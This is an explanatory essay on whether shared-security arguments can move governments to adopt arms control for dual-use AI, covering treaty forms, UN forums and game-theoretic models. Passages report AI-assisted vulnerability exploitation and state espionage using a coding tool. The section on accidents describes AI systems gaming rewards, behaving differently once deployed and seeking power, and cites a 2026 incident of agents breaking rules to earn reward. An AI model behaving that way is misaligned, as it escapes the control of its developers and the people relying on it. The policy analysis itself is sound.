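# Can arms-control and collective-security arguments move governments to regulate dual-use AI?

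## Dual-use AI, arms control and the forums where governments negotiate

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence with both civilian and military or harmful uses. The term covers complete systems, the trained models inside them, and the specialised chips that developers use to build and run those models. Since the early 2010s, governments have been negotiating over one part of the field, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some diplomats, researchers and campaigners want much broader rules. They argue that preventing states or anyone else from using AI to cause serious harm makes every state safer, so a government that accepts regulation protects its own security and gives up no real advantage. They often cite the treaties on nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, many of which rival states signed while they remained rivals.

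### What makes AI dual-use

The term "dual-use" has two senses, and people in these debates switch between them. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace it to the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. In the 1990s the office applied it to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful uses. Specialists in arms control and export control still use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. Elsewhere it has come to mean anything with a good or harmless main purpose and a harmful second use that its developers did not intend. An army that sorts its spare parts with an image-recognition program fits the first sense, though this probably troubles nobody. The second sense includes uses that involve no army, such as a criminal breaking into a hospital's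 computers with the help of a coding assistant.

Much of AI is dual-use in both senses. Righetti and Boulanin note reports that the US and Chinese militaries both use Llama models, which are made by the American company Meta. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) reports that a drug-discovery model generated 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours.

Computer security is perhaps the clearest case. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. Finding one takes the same search whether the finder then reports it, so that the maintainers can repair it, or writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the machine or take it over. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws with very little human help. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues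 (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave it a program's source code, asked it in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read, run and experiment. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that led to this discovery cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In a separate test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model wrote working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, wrote two in several hundred attempts.

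Carlini and colleagues did not train the model for this skill, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. The two abilities can improve at different rates for a while. Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but the gap closed within about a month. A developer can still filter a model's answers or choose who may use it. Anthropic did the latter, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out a plan to give the model first to organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

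Attackers meanwhile found other tools. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers were using software written for red teaming, the practice of attacking an organisation's systems with permission to test them. They ran it on cheap open models or on better ones through illegally resold access. The agency added that none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may gain more at first, but expect defenders to gain more in the end, as happened with earlier automated testing tools.

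### Arms control and its forms

Arms control is broader than disarmament, which means abolishing weapons. Larsen and Smith (2024), in *Arms Control at a Crossroads*, define it as an arrangement between states or other political bodies that regulates some part of their military strength or their capacity to build it. The concept took shape in the early 1960s, after proposals for general disarmament had failed to prevent a nuclear arms race and strategists began to look for partial measures. Its best-known formulation is from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, quoted by Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They argue that relations between military enemies contain "strong elements of mutual interest" in avoiding a war that neither side wants, limiting the cost and risk of the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. The claim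 that preventing misuse of AI is a shared interest comes directly from this argument.

Arms control does not strictly require a written treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts tacit restraint as arms control, citing the American and Soviet decisions to forgo neutron bombs. It also warns that arms control is the exception, and that states usually compete in military technology without such limits.

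Where states do agree, the agreements differ in what they leave each party free to do.

| Form | What a state accepts | Example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | To give up a weapon entirely | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people |
| Numerical limit | To hold no more than a fixed amount | START, on US and Soviet nuclear arms (1991) | A ceiling on the computing power that goes into training a model |
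| Rule on use | To keep a weapon but not use it in certain ways | Geneva Gas Protocol (1925) | Rules on how autonomous warships behave near other vessels |
| Non-proliferation | To stop a weapon or its ingredients from spreading | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Joint controls on the sale of advanced AI chips |
| Confidence-building measure | To share information or keep a line open, with no limit on weapons | US-Soviet hotline agreement (1963) | A hotline for serious AI incidents |

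Each AI counterpart targets one application or ingredient of AI. CNAS argues that a broader target would fail because AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a submarine. Soldiers everywhere understood "no gas", but pledging "no AI" would be like promising not to industrialise in the late nineteenth century. CNAS thinks states could still limit particular military uses, and gives the rule for warships as an example. Other navies can watch how a ship behaves, and each state remains free to write whatever software produces that behaviour.

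The ceiling on computing power is different because it applies to civilian laboratories as well as armies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The treaty uses operations, which are fairly easy to define and measure, as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a cap would not pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models trained within it. A ceiling that looks safe one year may therefore be too high a few years later, which is one reason the draft treaty also restricts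 research on algorithms.

Confidence-building measures require the least from governments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control proper, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology, and presents these measures as a Cold War tool that governments can use in the meantime.

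### Three purposes of arms control

Governments that sign the same agreement may want different things from it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes and ties each to a theory of why wars happen. People who blame war on arms industries and the cultures around them seek disarmament. Those who blame certain weapons, above all ones that reward whoever strikes first, seek stability by limiting the dangerous types and leaving the rest. Those who think some states are more aggressive than others seek an advantage for the peaceful states, which they believe prevents war. On this view, a negotiation can be a form of competition that each side conducts, in Maurer's phrase, "in the name of peace".

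Maurer's main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the interceptors that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's nuclear missiles. Within the Nixon administration, Secretary of State William Rogers and the arms control director Gerard Smith opposed interceptors as destabilising. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted twelve sites and believed that American electronics would make the system far superior to anything the Soviets could produce. The Senate then split 50-50 on paying for even the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund the full system soon, and came to support a strict limit that would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress allowed the United States to build. When they later thought that Congress might pay for four sites, the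 Defense Department asked for a four-to-one ratio in America's favour.

The treaty allowed each side two sites. It also allowed research to continue and let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that the advocates of advantage had insisted on. In December 2001, with the technology further along, the United States announced that it would leave. Rogers and Smith's camp had seen the treaty as a permanent settlement, while Laird and Packard's had seen it as a pause until conditions improved. Maurer's evidence comes mostly from the American side because, he says, documents on Soviet thinking are scarce, so the case establishes mixed motives only for the United States.

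The same mixture could arise with AI. A leading state might favour a ceiling that preserves its lead, while a state that is behind might favour a pause that lets it catch up, and either could present its proposal as a matter of common safety. Public statements already appeal to both common safety and strategic advantage. In announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic called on governments across the world to help defend shared software and also said that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

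### Rules for companies and restraint between states

"Regulating AI" can mean domestic regulation or arms control. In domestic regulation, a government restricts the companies and people under its own law, for example by requiring tests before a model goes on sale. In arms control, a government restricts itself because other governments will do the same. A country can impose strict rules on its AI companies while its army and intelligence services build what they like, and many governments would be comfortable with this.

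Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes they agreed to limit. Because private companies drive AI, some agreements between states would have to work through domestic law. A government that accepted a limit on AI training would have to enforce it on firms that took no part in the negotiations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's worry that companies in a race may undervalue the national interest. Qiao-Franco and Javadi, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, expect restrictions on AI to provoke dissent from companies that depend on overseas markets.

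Export controls are national rules that restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. They bind a country's own exporters, but their purpose is to restrain someone else. Groups of like-minded states, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, coordinate their lists of controlled items, and the states whose purchases are restricted usually have no say.

### Where governments negotiate

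The main forum for autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, who met for a major conference in November 2026, decide by consensus, meaning that a text passes if no party formally objects. A state that dislikes a proposal can stay silent and let it through, or block it alone by objecting. The CCW also covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a commercial model that finds software flaws.

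Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which includes every member state, handles disarmament and international security. The committee adopts draft resolutions by a simple majority of those voting and sends them to the full Assembly, where important questions of peace and security need a two-thirds majority. Abstentions do not count as votes, and no state has a veto. But the resolutions are recommendations. The Assembly can also open negotiations on a treaty or adopt one by vote, but a treaty binds only the states that join it.

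The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales, was first negotiated under a consensus rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and has never joined. A consensus rule therefore tends to produce either nothing or a text that the most reluctant military power will accept. A majority vote can produce a stronger text, but without the states whose weapons matter most. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a ban is hard to call a success if most of the world ratifies it but the weapon's producers and users do not.

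The Security Council has fifteen members, and a decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Unlike the General Assembly, it can impose obligations on every UN member. It could in principle impose rules on AI, but only if none of the five permanent members vetoed them.

At bilateral summits, such as those between the United States and China in November 2026, both leaders must agree. Their announcements are usually political promises unless they turn them into a treaty, which in the United States needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. CNAS finds that arms control is more feasible when it needs fewer countries, and a bilateral agreement needs only two. Governments also meet in other forums, such as the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, whose declarations states may endorse or ignore.

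### The question

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents that researchers who propose rules for military AI regularly model them on the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. Even if preventing misuse of AI serves every state's security, governments may decline to act on that reasoning. They may also sign an agreement for their own advantage and describe it as common safety. Judging whether arms-control and collective-security arguments can bring governments to regulate dual-use AI therefore requires finding out whether the arguments are sound, whether similar arguments produced the earlier treaties, and whether they have changed what governments now say, vote for and accept on AI.

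## The argument that preventing misuse is a shared security interest

In international relations, "collective security" has a narrower meaning than in everyday use: states agree that an attack on any of them, even by another member, concerns them all, and they promise to respond together. The League of Nations rested on that promise, as does the UN Charter, whose Chapter VII lets the Security Council identify a threat to peace and order sanctions or military action against whoever is responsible. The League also tried to build disarmament on the promise through its 1923 Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance, which offered help against aggression to states that reduced their arms, but Britain rejected the draft a year later. No state wants to disarm first and rely on an untested guarantee, because a state that keeps its weapons becomes far more dangerous once most others have disarmed.

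Collective defence is more modest. The members of NATO promise to help each other against an outside attacker and owe outsiders nothing.

Under common security, adversaries cooperate to avoid war but do not promise to help each other. The idea became known through the Palme Commission, a group of politicians and former officials from both Cold War blocs and from developing countries, which reported in 1982 under the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Its members argued that neither bloc could escape nuclear war by making the other less safe, so the two would have to seek safety together, even though they expected to remain enemies.

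Common security addresses a problem that John Herz described in 1950 as the security dilemma. Groups that fear attack acquire power to protect themselves, which makes others less secure, so the others prepare for the worst and the cycle continues. This can push states into competition even when none of them wants to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states are more likely to escape the dilemma by cooperating when being exploited does them little harm, when mutual restraint brings large gains, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence has the advantage and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic and finds that great powers are always in the dilemma and almost always compete.

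The case for AI rules as a shared interest is a common security argument. It assumes that rivals compete at least partly out of fear, because restraint will not reassure a state that wants to dominate and may encourage it. It becomes a collective security argument only when enforcement is added. Miles Brundage proposes common safety standards backed by tariffs, embargoes and, in extreme cases, a credible threat of action by the coalition of states that comply, in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Dodge and Hochberg want something closer to collective defence, in which the United States and its allies deny advanced AI to their adversaries (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026).

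### The argument in five premises

Supporters rarely set the argument out in full. It has roughly this form:

1. Misuse of AI harms the leading AI states as well as weaker ones.
2. No state can prevent that harm by acting alone.
3. The harm that a state avoids through common rules exceeds what restraint costs it.
4. Each state can see whether the others comply.
5. Governments act on reasons of this kind.

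If all five premises are true, a government that refuses common rules is making a mistake about its own security. Whether states can check compliance without exposing secrets is largely a technical question, and whether governments act on such reasons can be judged from their record. The other three premises are about interests, and their strength depends on who does the harm.

### Terrorists and criminals

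In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not undo nuclear deterrence. A state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, and it could smuggle bombs in if missile defences became perfect. He expects the worst effects to come from what he calls the democratisation of weapons of mass destruction, in which individuals and small groups would find it easier to make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this.

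Leading states have much to lose from misuse, since they have large cities and depend heavily on computers. The claim that none of them can protect itself alone is also fairly strong, because a government may police its own companies strictly and still face attackers who use a model somebody else released. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), misuse in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world, so even competitors have an interest in sharing some safety research.

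A state can do a good deal at home to prevent misuse, since ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that Britain's cyber security agency described. A treaty's benefit is therefore limited to preventing the harm that would remain after each state had taken sensible precautions. That harm may be modest for computer crime, but it is probably larger for an engineered disease, because a country cannot protect its population the way it patches software.

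How much governments give up through restraint varies just as widely. The Singapore document compares cooperation on AI safety to how Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety. Governments would give up little by adopting shared methods for testing whether a model helps with weapons, but a great deal by keeping capable models out of public hands. Fearon thinks the technology's civilian benefits will make cooperation against terrorists extremely difficult.

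Fearon expects attacks from groups "ambiguously connected with states", which complicates the argument that preventing misuse is a shared interest. A government that tolerates criminals who rob only foreigners, or that arms militants abroad, has less interest in stopping them than the countries they target do.

### Accidents and loss of control

An AI system could also cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the extreme case, in which people lose control of systems much more capable than themselves. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can see what a system does in training but mostly not why, so it may behave differently once in use. Almost any goal is easier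 to reach with more power and resources. As evidence that systems already break rules to earn reward, the paper cites investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving agents from OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

A loss of control on this scale would harm both the developer and its rival. No state could prevent it alone, because the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues note that a 2020 survey counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They conclude that both the United States and China have a vital interest in avoiding a race.

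It is harder to establish that the harm avoided exceeds the cost of restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tackle this with a model of two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the cost of catastrophe rise above it, since extinction could be far worse than victory is good. Four situations follow, depending on that cost and on how far ahead the leader is:

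- Both states pause, whatever the other does, because the possible catastrophe is so costly.
- Both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe more, while the laggard sees a chance to catch up.
- Both race, even if they know that this will probably end badly. This happens mostly when they are nearly level.

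A pause is more feasible when winning the race would bring less advantage. It is also more feasible when it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, because neither side can then be confident that a sprint would succeed.

The model shows that a pause can be rational for a self-interested state, and even for a leader whose rival keeps going, but not that one is rational now. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because people are taking the danger more seriously. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But American polls are weak evidence of what officials in Washington believe, and weaker evidence of what officials in Beijing believe.

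Some people doubt the danger. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could threaten security on their own, and he sees little value in trying to define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Others accept the danger and conclude that the United States should race to develop AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the country time to work on safety and a strong position from which to set the rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this works only if China does not attack first and the American government wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the current government does.

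### A rival's deliberate use

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign. Dodge and Hochberg report that the group attacked about thirty targets and got into roughly four. This misuse harmed a leading AI state but presumably benefited China, and other states with capable intelligence services can expect similar gains. Each would like its rivals to give up such operations while it continues its own, so an appeal to a shared interest in ending them has little basis.

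Dodge and Hochberg also reject the premise that no state can protect itself alone. They argue that the United States and its allies control the chips, the chipmaking tools and much of the expertise that advanced AI requires, so Washington should deny these to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without seeking anyone's agreement. They cite estimates that the advantage will last five to ten years. But their own evidence suggests serious gaps in the controls. They describe an alleged scheme in Singapore to hide the destination of servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They want stricter enforcement, which might help. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Denial may delay these countries, but it does nothing about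 criminals who use American models.

Rivals still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. Rendall and colleagues list several ways an AI race could cause one. Military AI could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Each side could misjudge the other's strength, because AI capability is much harder to count than missiles. A state might also strike early because it fears, perhaps wrongly, that its rival could soon find and destroy its nuclear forces. Sarah Kreps, in a collection by Kreps and colleagues, has similar worries but thinks the danger lies mainly in a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer.

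A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that rivals who cannot agree on limits arrange to warn each other. The arrangement would let both sides continue development while making surprises less damaging. This shared interest supports hotlines and notifications, but it is a weak reason to ask a state to give up a useful weapon.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how far a shared interest can move two self-interested states to regulate AI. Suppose that two similar states would each lose *c* by regulating AI, and that regulation by either one reduces the harm to each of them by *h*. A state that regulates alone gains *h* − *c*, so it benefits only if *c* is less than *h*. If both regulate, each gains 2*h* − *c*, so both benefit if *c* is less than 2*h*.

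| Cost of regulating (*c*) | Gain from regulating alone | Gain to each if both regulate | What self-interest recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | Regulate, whatever the rival does |
| 9 | −3 | 3 | Regulate only if the rival does too |
| 14 | −8 | −2 | Do not regulate |

If regulating costs a state less than 6, it should regulate whether or not others do. A treaty would still be welcome, but a government that refuses to act until others do is using them as an excuse. Between 6 and 12, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, because both gain from a treaty but each would gain more, a full 6, by doing nothing while the other regulates. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the major powers are reluctant to accept significant rules without credible assurance that their competitors will do the same, which would put them in this middle range. Above 12,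 no assurance would help, because each state would be worse off even if both complied perfectly.

The shared-security argument is therefore most useful in the middle range, where a government would regulate under a treaty but not alone. It can also work by changing a government's estimates. Persuading officials that the harm is larger than they thought, or that restraint is less burdensome, may move a state from refusal to a treaty, or from a treaty to acting alone. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri doubts that sacrificing regulation to win a race brings much security.

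The numbers fit terrorism and accidents reasonably well, because one state's precautions protect both. They need adjusting for a rival's deliberate attacks, because a state that restrains its own hackers or weapons protects only the other side. Acting alone then brings it −*c*, which is never worthwhile, and a treaty brings it 6 − *c* instead of 12 − *c*. A treaty is therefore worthwhile only if the cost is below 6, rather than 12. The cost is also higher, because it now includes the value of the weapon the state gives up.

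### Relative gains

So far each state has cared only about its own result. Now suppose the states differ in how much they lose by regulating. The leader loses 11, because slowing down hurts it more, and the follower loses 3. Compared with neither regulating, a treaty gives the leader a net gain of 1 and the follower a net gain of 9, so both would sign if they cared only about their own gains.

Realists in international relations think that a rival would not. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that states have no authority above them, so a partner may later become an enemy. A state will therefore decline or leave an arrangement that brings it large gains if it believes its partners are gaining more. In the example, a leader that subtracts half of its rival's gain of 9 from its own gain of 1 scores 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and refuses. Grieco's own formula instead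 subtracts a share *k* of the gap between the two gains, where *k* measures how sensitive the state is to falling behind. With *k* at one half, the leader scores 1 − 4 = −3. It refuses whenever *k* is above one eighth, so even mild rivalry is enough to prevent this deal.

Worries about AI rules are often of this type. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind in the most advanced models and hardware, and would benefit from slowing everyone else. They also expect China to cheat. If the follower in the example signs the treaty and then ignores it, the leader ends up with 6 − 11 = −5, and the follower gains 6 without giving anything up. Rendall and colleagues read China's position differently and doubt that the country is racing to superintelligence at all.

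Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepts the realist starting point but finds Grieco too pessimistic. He objects that Grieco ignores what happens if states do not cooperate. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an alliance however much more its ally gains from it. He also shows that Grieco's formula can contradict the rule it is supposed to express. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the state scores 0.5 and cooperates, although its partner gains more.

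In the example, Lieshout's point about the alternative gives the leader good reason to refuse the treaty, even if it ignores relative position. The follower's cost of 3 is below 6, so it would regulate even without a treaty. The leader would then gain 6 without signing, but only 1 if it signed. The treaty is still worth something overall, since it would add 6 to the follower's gain and take 5 from the leader's. If the follower gave the leader a concession worth 5.5, both would be half a point better off than without the treaty, without changing their relative position. Such bargains are difficult in practice. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that each side tries to extract political concessions in exchange for arms control, and that political leaders avoid looking eager in case the other side demands more.

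The best-known liberal reply is that relative gains matter less than realists think. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that they impede cooperation between two states, but impede it much less when there are more than two. One reason is that a state that refuses a deal falls behind all those that accept it. Relative gains also matter much less if the states were not already in a prisoner's dilemma. In an exchange published in 1993 as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument.

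For AI, the concession that relative gains count between two states matters most. Roussel and colleagues model the race as a contest between two because the necessary computing power and talent are so concentrated. Snidal's reply is therefore weak for limits on the most advanced AI. It is stronger for cheap measures against terrorists, which many states could join and most would want to take anyway. A loss of control that ruined everyone would leave no relative position to protect, but officials might not see it that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was lagging behind a rival.

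### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, thought that arms control fails for a more basic reason. In his 1992 book *House of Cards*, he argued that states arm because of their political quarrels. They will not give up weapons that matter to a serious quarrel, and by the time the quarrel fades and they readily agree to limits, the weapons are no longer much of a threat. Keith Payne, in his foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, recalls Gray's frequent joke: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?"

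There is evidence for this view. Dodge notes that the Soviet Union greatly increased the number and lethality of its strategic warheads after the 1972 agreements. In 2002, when relations were better, Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their offensive forces, the same year the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Dodge and Hochberg find AI an even less favourable case, because the same technology underlies both the weapons and the civilian economy.

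But the paradox assumes that states hostile on one issue are hostile on all of them. Two states can be bitterly opposed over territory and still both fear an accident. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and the following year, while the Cold War continued, they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Weisiger thinks that leaders needed the crisis to make the danger real to them, and that nothing comparable has happened since. A scare doesn't reliably have this effect, either. He doubts that the Able Archer incident of 1983, in which Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack, made governments much more open to agreement.

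Gray and his critics are also measuring different things. The hotline did not end the rivalry or stop the arms build-up, so by that standard arms control between enemies failed. The Palme Commission's idea was less ambitious, and so is the most plausible version of the AI argument. Gray's paradox is a serious objection to a treaty under which the United States and China would give up AI weapons they consider decisive. It is a much weaker objection to cooperation on keeping pathogen-design tools away from terrorists, because neither state would have to yield on Taiwan or any other dispute between them.

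### Rules written by those who already have the technology

States that are not in the lead have a different complaint. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and requires every other party to go without. India, which never joined, has long called it discriminatory. On this view, non-proliferation is a cartel whose members call a technology's spread dangerous and keep the advantage for themselves.

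Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, have adopted the word "cartel" for their own proposal on AI. They think a universal AI treaty is hopeless because civilian and military systems are nearly identical and inspections would expose too much. They recommend an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to keep military systems distinguishable, such as separate hardware or technical markers. Companies would join partly for better prices and access to lucrative markets. A state outside the group could see this as confirming the old complaint.

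Both China and the United States face this accusation. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and called for technology sharing. Dodge and Hochberg regard this as a way for a country that is close behind to acquire the leader's technology and slow the leader with rules. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) argues that while Washington enforces controls that target China, it is unlikely to persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system.

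Defenders of such rules can reply that outsiders benefit too. A state with no AI industry may suffer as much from an engineered epidemic as a state with a large one, and it bears little of the cost of regulating the companies that might cause such an epidemic. This reply is fair where the rule prevents a harm that outsiders also face, but much weaker where the rule denies them chips or models they want for hospitals and factories. The usual remedy is to share the peaceful uses of the technology in return for restraint, as the nuclear treaty promises. Dodge and Hochberg warn that this can backfire, since some of the technology and trained staff spread by the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s ended up in weapons programmes.

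Motives are hard to prove, and a rule can protect everybody while also favouring the states that wrote it. Outsiders can, however, check whether the leading states limit themselves. Members of Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would have to accept standards for their own military systems, whereas a chip embargo restricts mainly the buyer. Rules that bind the leading states are easier to defend as common security, but those states give up more under them and so are less likely to offer them.

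## What would show that an argument moved a government

The shared-security argument assumes that governments act on reasons about common danger. A government's new support for AI rules does not prove that assumption, because the government may have adopted the argument's language without changing any policy, or changed its policy for unrelated reasons. It helps to ask separately how much the government changed and why.

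### How far the government moved

A position change is a shift in what a government says, votes for, signs or carries out. The usual steps, from cheapest to most costly, are:

1. Statement: a minister or ambassador speaks in favour of rules.
2. Vote: the government supports a resolution, usually a non-binding one.
3. Negotiating mandate: it agrees to start talks on a treaty.
4. Signature: it signs, and promises not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.
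5. Ratification: it accepts the treaty as binding law, often after a vote in parliament.
6. Implementation: it destroys weapons, passes laws or admits inspectors.

The early steps are weak evidence because a government can take them without believing the argument. A speech may be meant for voters at home. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a state can vote for one it does not intend to follow. Even a mandate to negotiate commits a state to little under a consensus rule, because the state can still block whatever the talks produce. Sceptical states may go further and accept a weak agreement to relieve social pressure, which the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla calls deflective cooperation.

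An example with invented numbers shows why a burdensome step is stronger evidence of persuasion than an easy one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument has convinced a certain government. A convinced government would make a supportive statement 80 per cent of the time and an unconvinced one 60 per cent of the time, because statements are easy to make. After such a statement, the observer should raise the estimate only to 25 per cent. If the government instead ratified and carried out a burdensome treaty, which a convinced government would do 50 per cent of the time and an unconvinced one 5 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to about 71 per cent.

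That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that one unconvinced government in twenty would ratify. A government that fears sanctions might carry out a treaty it thinks foolish, and a government with no AI industry might ratify a limit on training because it has nothing to limit. If an unconvinced government would ratify half the time, as a convinced one would, the observer learns nothing from ratification and should stay at 20 per cent. A difficult step therefore makes it unlikely that a government is only talking, but it does not reveal the motive, and how difficult the step is depends on what the government was doing before.

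Governments also reverse their positions. The United States voted against the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998, signed it in President Clinton's last weeks in office, and announced under President Bush in 2002 that it would not ratify. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that Poland and the Baltic states would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which all four had ratified.

### What else could have moved it

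Persuasion has at least four rivals as an explanation, and each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Explanation | What internal memos would show | Timing of the change | Who else moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Officials cite the argument and revise their estimates of harm or cost | After officials meet the argument, with circumstances much the same | Governments that heard the argument, even if their interests differ |
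| A shock that alters interests | Officials discuss an attack, accident or new weapon | Soon after the event | Governments that the event threatens, whatever they had heard |
| Side-payments or coercion | Offers, threats and linked deals | Close to an aid package, a sanction or a trade concession | Governments that depend on the same powerful state |
| Social pressure | Worry about isolation, with no new view of security | Close to a vote or a campaign | Allies and neighbours, in clusters |
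| A change of leadership | New officials with views they held before taking office | Soon after an election or succession | Often nobody |

A shock and an argument can both help explain why a government acted. The Cuban Missile Crisis was a shock, but it might have led only to more missiles if nobody had already worked out the case for a hotline and a test ban.

Internal memos would be the best evidence, but governments usually keep them secret for decades. Anyone judging AI policy in 2026 has to rely mostly on when a government acted and which others did too. Comparing governments is of limited use because it works best when two have similar interests and only one has heard the argument, and nearly all governments send diplomats to the same UN meetings, where they hear the same speeches.

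### Persuasion among negotiators

*Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (Ulbert, Risse and Müller, 2004) calls such negotiations a hard case for persuasion because diplomats have instructions to advance their country's interests. The paper distinguishes arguing from bargaining. A negotiator who bargains makes demands, threats and promises, and the other side asks only whether they are credible. A negotiator who argues claims that something is true or right and appeals to an authority that both sides accept, such as an earlier treaty, scientific evidence or an audience. The difference matters most to weak states, which cannot credibly threaten the United States but can quote a treaty it has signed.

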